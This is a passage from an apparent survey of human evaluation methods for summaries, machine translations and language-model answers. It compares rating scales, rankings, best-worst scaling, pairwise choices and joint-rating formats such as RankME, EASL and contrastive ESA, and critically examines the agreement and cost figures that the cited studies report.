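Steen and Markert conclude that ratings may work better when many summaries are similar on the quality in question. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021). Their crowd workers judged whether summaries by four systems were faithful to the source article. Some protocols had workers rate each summary, either from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Another used best-worst scaling, in which workers saw all four summaries and named the most and least consistent. The study used 100 articles from each of two news collections, with three annotators per summary.

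| Articles | Format | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Rating, 1–5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Rating, 1–10 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| XSum | Rating, 1–5 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum | Rating, 1–10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| XSum | Best-worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Best-worst scaling was far more repeatable than rating on the CNN/DailyMail articles, where the systems' average ratings lay between 3.86 and 4.02 on the five-point scale. Ratings were slightly more repeatable on XSum, where the averages ran from 2.79 to 3.43. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend best-worst scaling when summaries are similar in quality and consider ratings viable when quality varies.

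The two recommendations may be compatible. Two summaries without repetition are equally good in that respect, so annotators who compare them have no difference to find. Two summaries that both deserve a 4 for factual consistency can still contain different errors, and comparing them may help an annotator notice which error is worse. On this reading, comparison helps when differences are small but hurts when there are none. Neither study tested this directly. Best-worst scaling also forces fewer arbitrary choices than a full ranking of five.

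The evidence from CNN/DailyMail is also weaker than the gap between 0.46 and 0.88 suggests, because each correlation was calculated from four systems whose ratings were so close that chance could easily reorder them.

Tang and colleagues also report how often a summary's annotators disagreed, meaning that they did not all give it the same judgement. On CNN/DailyMail, they disagreed on 88% of summaries with the five-point scale and 75% with best-worst scaling. Much of that gap comes from the number of possible answers. Three annotators choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time on a five-point scale and 84% of the time with best-worst scaling, where each summary is best, worst or neither. Both formats therefore had disagreement rates about nine percentage points below chance.

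Individual ratings were also unstable over time. When 43 workers repeated some of their judgements after a week, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale.

### Best-worst scaling outside model outputs

The best-known evidence for best-worst scaling comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using two formats. In one, twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, and the researchers scored the terms with the best-minus-worst rule. Each format used about 64,000 annotations.

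The split-half correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated 180 terms a second time, they gave a different answer in 37% of cases.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach the 0.95 that ratings achieved: three per term instead of ten. But each best-worst annotation shows four terms and asks for two choices, so annotators made six choices per term, compared with ten ratings, and read each term twelve times, compared with ten. Reading a word takes little time, so the format probably did save effort here. With summaries or essays, most of the work is reading, and the saving could disappear.

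*Bringing Structure into Summaries* (2017) reports a result in the other direction. Crowd workers judged the importance of individual statements from a set of documents, again not model outputs. When the researchers repeated the collection for one of three topics, scores from ratings correlated at 0.82 with the first run and scores from comparisons at only 0.69. As a kind of outside criterion, the researchers used the importance scores to grade 58 summaries from an earlier evaluation campaign, and found the scores from both formats similarly useful. Comparisons were therefore less repeatable but no worse for the scores' intended purpose, although one topic is limited evidence.

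### Ranking against Direct Assessment in 2016

Before WMT replaced ranking with Direct Assessment in 2017, its organisers ran both formats on the same translation systems. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) reports correlations between the two sets of system scores for seven language pairs, ranging from 0.920 (Romanian to English) to 0.997 (Czech to English).

One very good or very bad system can produce a high correlation by itself, and the worst Czech-to-English system was far behind the rest. But the correlation is still 0.98 for the other five systems, so that outlier doesn't explain the agreement. The two formats also put the same system first in five of the seven language pairs. In the other two, Finnish to English and Russian to English, the leaders were statistically tied in the official ranking.

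The trial changed more than the format. Researchers did the ranking, while crowd workers did the rating and compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the source. The order of the systems stayed the same despite all these changes, which is reassuring. But if one format had done better, nobody could have said whether the format or the annotators were the cause.

Graham estimated that ranking took about eight hours of annotation per system and that Direct Assessment would take about two and a half. Quality checks removed about half of the crowd workers' ratings that year, so if the estimate covers only ratings that pass, the paid time would be nearer five hours. Direct Assessment found almost as many significant differences between systems as ranking did. Graham calls the comparison of judgement counts unfair to Direct Assessment because only the ranking format merged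 identical translations. When several systems produced the same sentence, annotators ranked it once and the result counted for each of them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the systems of 2016 often made obvious mistakes. Ranking and direct rating are more likely to agree when the differences between outputs are easy to see.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Two formats can give the same results for systems but different results for single outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers by the language model Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings implied the same preferences as the choices.

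| | Chose answer 1 | Called them equal | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Rated them equal | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Rated answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs, which is not much above the 33% expected by chance with these frequencies of ties and preferences. In most of the other 59.4%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats produced opposite preferences for 14.2% of all pairs.

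Some of the disagreement arises because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the pairwise format by comparing a fourth worker's choice with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called the answers equal. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices in the table is 63.1%. Comparing the two formats therefore produced about as much disagreement as comparing annotators within the pairwise format. But the table combines several people's judgements on both sides, so one would expect somewhat better agreement there, and the difference in format may explain why it was not higher.

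Comparisons and ratings disagreed more often when the two answers had similar ratings. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Annotators tend to check an answer against the request when they see it alone, but focus on the differences when they see two together.

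In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the feedback format could change which model wins. They trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. Each scoring model then selected the best of 64 Alpaca answers to every prompt. Human annotators compared both the selected answers and ordinary Alpaca answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts.

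When annotators chose between two answers, ordinary Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the version selected with ratings 39.2%, and the version selected with choices 45.1%. When annotators rated the answers separately, the version selected with ratings gained 5 percentage points over ordinary Alpaca, and the version selected with choices gained 4.3. Each version therefore scored higher than the other under the format used to train its scoring model.

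The reversal is weak evidence. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The lead did shrink, from 5.9 points under pairwise choices to almost zero under ratings. That change could also be partly chance, although the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator.

### Side-by-side judgement by professional translators

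More recent work has tested comparison on stronger systems and with more skilled annotators. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. For each language pair, they selected five pairs of systems that an automatic measure couldn't reliably tell apart. The translators worked in three ways:

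- They marked errors in one translation at a time.
- They marked errors in two translations shown side by side.
- They saw two translations side by side and said which was better or much better, or that they were about the same, without marking errors.

The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. Song and colleagues converted every judgement into "better", "equal" or "worse" before calculating alpha, so these figures are more comparable than most.

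| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Choosing between translations without marking errors gave hardly any more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time. Marking errors side by side gave the clearest gain, but only for German, partly because translators treated shared mistakes more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both only 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately, and 68% when they saw them together. Inconsistent marking creates differences between equally good translations, which would also explain why ties were rare in the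 separate format.

All three formats put the systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, between two English-to-German systems, plain choices reversed the order, but not significantly. Song and colleagues attribute the reversal to the high number of ties and conclude that plain choices are less able to detect subtle differences. Their significance tests don't support this conclusion, since at the 5% level plain choices separated eight of the ten pairs and each of the error-marking formats separated six. Some of these results may be false positives of the kind Steen and Markert simulated, because there were only 8 translators for one language pair and 10 for the other, and the tests didn't account for which translator made each judgment.

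Song and colleagues estimate that asking raters only to choose the better of two translations costs about a third less than asking them to mark errors in one translation at a time. This saving holds only when raters compare a few chosen pairs of systems. To compare all pairs of ten systems, they would have to read each translation nine times, rather than once to mark its errors.

The baseline was also error marking, which takes longer than giving a single number, so the study can't show whether choices work better than plain ratings. The translators had marked the single translations in 2023, a year before the side-by-side work, so practice or changed habits could account for some of the differences. One Chinese-to-English translator marked far more errors than the others, and excluding that person's segments left 220 of the 377 segments.

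Two other recent studies come closer to testing plain ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality using both ratings and pairwise choices. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and correlated it with the group's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Experts used the rating scale differently, with one giving the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Experts who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some used ties to avoid difficult choices.

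*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a format in which annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5, then say which is better and whether it is slightly or much better. Including preference strength in the win rates didn't change the order of the models, but letting annotators express it made them more confident in their answers. A typical evaluation used 800 prompts and about 65 annotators.

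### Length, number of outputs and annotator skill

Comparison requires annotators to keep several outputs in mind, so it should work best with short ones. Song and colleagues found some support for this when they divided their segments into three groups by length. In both side-by-side formats, translators agreed most about the shortest segments. Bojar and colleagues had similarly found that when annotators ranked up to five translations, agreement was reasonable only for short sentences. But long texts are also harder to rate, because they contain more errors of different kinds. The evidence shows that comparison gets harder with length, but it doesn't show that rating works better than comparison for long texts.

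None of these experiments varied the number of outputs on the screen while keeping everything else the same. Annotators saw five summaries in Steen and Markert's study, four in Tang and colleagues' study and two translations in Song and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed too. Steen and Markert's annotators didn't have to read the source article, because coherence and repetition are visible in the summary alone. Ranking five outputs would be more demanding if annotators had to check each one against a long document.

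It is also unclear how much the rater's skill matters. Crowd workers seemed to benefit considerably from ranking when they judged coherence, but simple choices between outputs barely improved agreement among professional translators. Professionals may already have a steadier standard and so have less need of a second output for comparison. Song and colleagues suggest that comparison might help crowd workers more, but they tested only professionals. Separating the effect of skill from the effect of the task would require a study in which both groups judged the same outputs in both formats.

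## Formats that show several outputs and still ask for ratings

Annotators who rank outputs see several together and have to put them in order, while annotators who rate outputs one at a time do neither. An evaluator can combine the two methods by showing several outputs on one screen and asking for a numerical rating of each.

Annotators who rate several summaries shown together can give equally good ones the same rating. This avoids the arbitrary choices that Steen and Markert's annotators faced when they had to rank equally good summaries without ties. Annotators can also show how much better one summary is than another, and they can rate all of them low if all of them are bad. Seeing the summaries together lets them check that better ones have higher ratings, which is difficult when the summaries appear on separate screens several minutes apart.

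### Joint and separate viewing

Seeing outputs together can change what annotators value, as well as how consistent they are. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27. Hsee argued that this happened because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another number to compare it with.

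Something similar probably happens with model outputs. An annotator who reads one summary may not notice that it omits an important fact, but will notice if the summary beside it includes the fact. The omission is a flaw whether or not the annotator notices it, so ratings should be more accurate when the summaries are shown together. The case for showing outputs together is weaker for style. If an answer seems dull only beside a livelier one, a user who sees it alone may not mind, and separate ratings could better predict that user's satisfaction.

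### RankME

In magnitude estimation, annotators see a reference output with a preset number, such as 100. They give 200 to an output that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good, and the scale has no upper limit. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) extended the method by having annotators judge the outputs of all systems against each other as well as against the reference.

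They tested it on three systems that turn structured data about a restaurant into a short description. Crowd workers judged 100 outputs from each system, with three workers per output, using RankME, plain magnitude estimation and an ordinary six-point scale. In one version, workers answered questions about naturalness, overall quality and informativeness in a single task. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the restaurant data. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators' numbers match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

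| Question | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, separate task | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, separate task | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, separate task | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness, single task | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality, single task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness, single task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

RankME adds a comparison between systems to magnitude estimation. When each question was a separate task, this raised agreement on every question, by between 0.03 and 0.15. The results were mixed when a single task covered all the questions. RankME produced lower agreement than magnitude estimation on quality and than the six-point scale on informativeness. For overall quality, separating the questions helped more than changing the format, raising agreement on the six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41.

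Better agreement did not clearly make it easier to tell the systems apart. With separate tasks, only RankME, of the three formats, distinguished all three systems on quality, but only plain magnitude estimation did so on informativeness.

Evaluators also have to be careful when they average magnitudes. If the reference has a score of 100 and two workers give an output 200 and 50, one thinks the output is twice as good as the reference and the other thinks it is half as good. These opinions should cancel out, but their ordinary mean is 125. The geometric mean, √(200 × 50), is 100, the same as the reference.

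The organisers of the E2E challenge, a competition between systems that write restaurant descriptions, then used RankME on a larger scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that crowd workers saw five randomly chosen outputs for the same data, from a pool of 21 systems, and could declare ties. The organisers scored the systems with TrueSkill, which uses only wins, losses and ties, so the final ranking did not reflect how far apart the ratings were. This may have made little difference, since Novikova and colleagues had found in the earlier test with three systems that TrueSkill gave the same order as the workers' numbers on all three questions. An evaluator who intends to use TrueSkill could ask for a plain ranking with ties, so that annotators need not give numbers.

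### EASL

Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, proposed a format called EASL, which also shows five items at a time but keeps the numbers. Annotators score each item on a fixed scale, which the method converts to run from 0 to 1. For every item, the method stores two quantities, α and β, which both start at 1. A score of s adds s to α and 1 − s to β. The item's current estimate is

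(α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

After three scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, α is 3.4 and β is 1.6, so the estimate is 2.4/3 = 0.8. The estimate is always the average of the scores. The values of α and β also define a probability distribution (a beta distribution), and the method uses its spread to decide what to show next. In each round, it picks the items with the widest spread and tends to show each one alongside items with similar estimates.

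The spread depends only on an item's average score and number of scores. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 give the same spread as 0.4, 1 and 1, so the method doesn't collect extra judgements when annotators disagree about an item.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested EASL with crowd workers who judged how common 150 English verbs are and how liberal or conservative 150 political statements are. They compared the results with the verbs' frequencies in a large collection of texts and with earlier ratings of the statements. For the verbs, two rounds of EASL came about as close to the correct order as three separate ratings per verb. For the statements, four rounds did about as well as six ratings. In both cases EASL needed a third fewer ratings, but not necessarily a third less time.

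They also tested a version that used only how annotators ranked the five items. It recovered the order about as efficiently as EASL but moved the political statements' scores towards the middle of the scale. For one statement that the earlier raters had put at 0, the conservative end, the order-only version gave 29.9 out of 100, EASL gave 7.4 and separate ratings gave 7.1. For a statement at 100, the scores were 75.8, 91.9 and 91.7. Rating the items together therefore preserved the levels about as well as rating them separately.

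In a third experiment, workers scored translations by ten German-to-English systems. EASL matched the official WMT order with fewer judgements than separate ratings needed. Because WMT had produced that order from separate ratings, the experiment can't show that EASL is more accurate than separate ratings.

EASL differs from separate rating in two ways: it shows five items together, and it chooses which five. Without a condition that showed five random items, we cannot tell how much each change contributed. Choosing the items could also bias the ratings, because annotators may mark an output down when it appears beside strong ones. A method that groups strong outputs together would then underrate them, whereas random grouping would affect all systems about equally.

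### Ranking first, then rating

Other formats have annotators rank the outputs before rating them. Mounica Maddela and colleagues introduced one such format, Rank and Rate, in 2022 to evaluate simplified sentences. Annotators group the outputs by the main kind of edit, such as deleting words or splitting a sentence, rank the outputs within each group, and then rate every output from 0 to 100. 3DGen-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for systems that generate 3D objects, also has annotators rank before they score.

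Grouping makes ranking easier because annotators compare similar outputs. For example, choosing the better of two shortened sentences is easier than comparing a shortened sentence with one that keeps everything in simpler words. The ratings then put outputs from all the groups on one scale.

A forced order can carry over into the ratings. An annotator who had to rank two equally good outputs second and third may then score them 80 and 77 to stay consistent, and that invented gap would affect the average scores. Allowing ties in the ranking should prevent most of this. An evaluator could measure the effect by having half the annotators skip the ranking and rate the same outputs on the same screen.

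### How contrastive ESA was tested

The most detailed test of joint rating is *Contrastive ESA*, from July 2026, which varied the number of translations on screen. Annotators mark errors in each translation and then score it using written descriptions of each part of the scale. A score of 85 to 100 means the translation needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision, and 0 to 20 means someone would have to translate the text again.

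Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations of 38 documents (97 segments) from news, social media and narrated videos. Each document had ten translations, nine by machine systems and one by a human translator. The researchers added two duplicates to check whether annotators judged the same translation consistently, then showed the 12 translations one, two, three or four at a time.

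In this table, disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same translation, in points out of 100. Stability is the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the ranking of systems from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | Stability |
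|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The researchers recommend three translations per screen and conclude that the protocol consistently gives better annotations than the alternatives. The time saving is the best-supported part of their conclusion. Showing three translations cut the time per segment by 31%, and showing two cut it by 29%. The saving varied by type of text. For news, the time fell from 81 seconds to 43, but for social media posts it was 55 seconds with one translation and 56 with three.

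Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw translations together. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so more than half of the overall time saving came with marking fewer errors. The lower counts don't support the argument that joint viewing helps because an error in one translation alerts the annotator to the same error in another. However, annotators may have stopped marking trivial errors once they had seen serious ones alongside them.

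The evidence on consistency is weaker still. Disagreement between annotators fell by 3 points with three translations but by only 1 point with two or four, and there is no obvious reason why three should work best. Annotators disagreed with themselves slightly more with three translations than with one, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Stability rose by 0.011, which corresponds to less than one pair of systems changing order.

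### Smaller gaps as well as smaller disagreements

Lower disagreement is useful only if the differences between systems stay the same size. If every score moved halfway towards 75, annotators would disagree half as much, but the systems would also be half as far apart and no easier to distinguish. The systems' published averages show that something like this happened.

| Translations on screen | Average of the ten systems | Standard deviation of the ten averages | Standard deviation divided by disagreement | Place of the human translation |
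|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 6.4 | 0.32 | 5th |
| 2 | 79.7 | 4.8 | 0.26 | tied 4th |
| 3 | 76.9 | 5.4 | 0.32 | 3rd |
| 4 | 76.8 | 5.0 | 0.26 | 3rd |

Showing three translations instead of one reduced disagreement by 15% and the spread of the systems by 16%. Their ratio therefore hardly changed, which would explain why stability hardly changed either. With two or four translations, the systems moved closer together while disagreement fell only slightly, and stability was lowest in these two conditions.

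The ten systems also averaged almost 7 points more with two translations on screen than with one, although *Contrastive ESA* describes the overall distribution of scores as the same in all four conditions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 80.4 to 85.4, from the top of the "good" range into the "very good" range. An evaluator checking whether a system meets a fixed standard would need to keep the number of translations per screen constant, and couldn't compare the result with scores from a study that used a different number.

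The human translation gained more than most. Four machine systems scored higher than the human when annotators saw one translation at a time, but only two did when they saw three together. Command A, a model adapted for translation, went from 1 point above the human to 3.2 points below. Perhaps annotators recognised the strengths of the human version only when they saw it beside the others, as Hsee's buyers did with the larger dictionary. With only 97 segments, chance could also explain a shift of this size. Still, anyone claiming that machines translate better than people should check that the result holds in both formats.

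The experiment only partly tests joint against separate viewing, because annotators in the one-translation condition still saw all 12 translations of the document, on 12 screens, and could easily compare them and go back to change earlier scores. Annotators who saw only one translation of each document might have differed more from those who saw three at once.

A smaller campaign with four systems tested the new instructions and scale without showing translations together. Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 points under the older protocol to 13.4, nearly as large a drop as from showing three translations. The time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. *Contrastive ESA* also reports a gain in stability, but its figure fell from 0.964 to 0.962. Clearer descriptions of the scale may therefore improve agreement as much as a new screen layout, and evaluators can add them to any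 rating format.

### Neighbours on the screen

The researchers also compared scores for the same system's translation when it appeared beside stronger and weaker translations. Stronger neighbours lowered the score by about 0.5 points on average. The effect was largest in the recommended format with three translations, at 0.6 or 1.4 points depending on how they measured the neighbours' strength. The neighbours' similarity and the translation's position on the screen made almost no difference.

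*Contrastive ESA* treats the effect of strong neighbours as negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems. This holds for most pairs but not all. With three translations on screen, the top two systems were 0.6 points apart, and two others were only 0.1 apart. Random selection of neighbours is a better defence, because it keeps comparisons within the study fair. But the systems in this study were mostly good, and a translation might gain much more than half a point from appearing beside two terrible ones.

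Even so, an average of joint ratings depends much less on the other systems than a rank does. Judging by these figures, adding one strong system would lower the neighbouring scores by only about a point.

### Choosing between ratings and comparisons

An evaluation can also use ratings and comparisons at different stages. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for finding the best few items, such as language models or job applicants, in a large pool with a limited budget. After each answer, the method determines whether the evaluator next gives one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or compares two items.

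Their model puts both kinds of judgement on one scale. Each item i has a quality θ_i, and the probabilities are

P(i beats j) = Φ(b × (θ_i − θ_j))

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(a × (θ_i − t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A rating is in effect a comparison with a fixed threshold t, and a and b measure how accurate annotators are at each task.

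Goldberger and Rudi assume that a rating of a random item is correct 75% of the time and a comparison of two random items 85% of the time. In their set-up, this gives a = 0.316 and b = 0.439, with t = 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16 for quality. Two strong items with qualities of 6 and 5 would get a thumbs-up 97% and 94% of the time, so it would take a great many ratings to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 67% of the time. Comparisons are therefore much better at ordering strong items, though ratings are useful for discarding weak ones with little effort.

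The method estimates a cut-off that the best items should exceed. It then chooses the judgement that, per unit of budget, most reduces the expected loss from items being on the wrong side of the cut-off. Near the end, it switches to a rule based only on whether the next answer could change the selection.

The experiments were simulations without human annotators. The pools ranged from 10 to 160 items, and the budget was 4 units per item. A rating used 1 unit and a comparison used 2 or 3. In the example Goldberger and Rudi show in detail, the method used the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, then moved gradually to comparisons between items near the cut-off. They measured how far the quality of the selected items fell short of the true best. This shortfall was 1.3 to 15.9 times as large with ratings alone as with the mixture.

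Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. At three times the cost, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. The case for mixing therefore depends heavily on the relative cost. *Contrastive ESA* gives a rough idea of this ratio for translations. Annotating two translations on one screen took about 111 seconds per segment, only 1.4 times as long as annotating one alone, because annotators could read the source once for both. That task included marking errors, so the ratio for simple choices may differ. But if a comparison costs less than two ratings, separate ratings probably add little to the search for the best systems.

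A simple schedule also did nearly as well as the full method. Goldberger and Rudi spent the first half of the budget only on ratings and the second half only on comparisons, still choosing the items adaptively. The shortfall was larger than the full method's in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, and slightly smaller in the other two.

The simulated annotators behaved according to the model that the method assumes, with some deliberate exceptions. The most damaging exception made annotators more accurate than the method assumed. With 160 items, this left the shortfall 74% larger than if the method had used the true accuracy, because its estimates for items with several thumbs-up became too certain too early. Sending out judgements in large batches, with only four rounds, made the shortfall 31% to 145% larger than updating the method after every answer. Evaluators who hire annotators usually do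 work in batches, but with smaller batches (32 rounds) the shortfall was only 5% to 8% larger.

Goldberger and Rudi also designed the method to give no credit for learning the average quality of the whole pool, since this doesn't affect which items are best. That is sensible for selection, but it removes one of the main reasons to collect ratings for an evaluator who also wants to know whether the best system is any good.

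### Long outputs and large pools

Joint rating has the same practical limit as ranking, because annotators can keep only so much text in mind. RankME and EASL used five items per screen, but these were mostly single words, short statements or sentences, and the restaurant descriptions averaged about 24 words. Of six annotators in the *Contrastive ESA* study, which used whole documents, two said they could handle at most two translations at once, three said three, and one said four.

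If annotators see 12 translations of a document in groups of three, only 12 of the 66 possible pairs appear side by side. To compare the other 54, the evaluator has to rely on annotators using the scale the same way from one screen to the next, which showing outputs together was supposed to make unnecessary. Changing the groups from document to document spreads the direct comparisons over all pairs of systems, but each pair then has far fewer of them. For reports of several pages, even two outputs may be too many to show at once, and an evaluator may do better to show matching passages together, then ask for a separate rating of each complete report.
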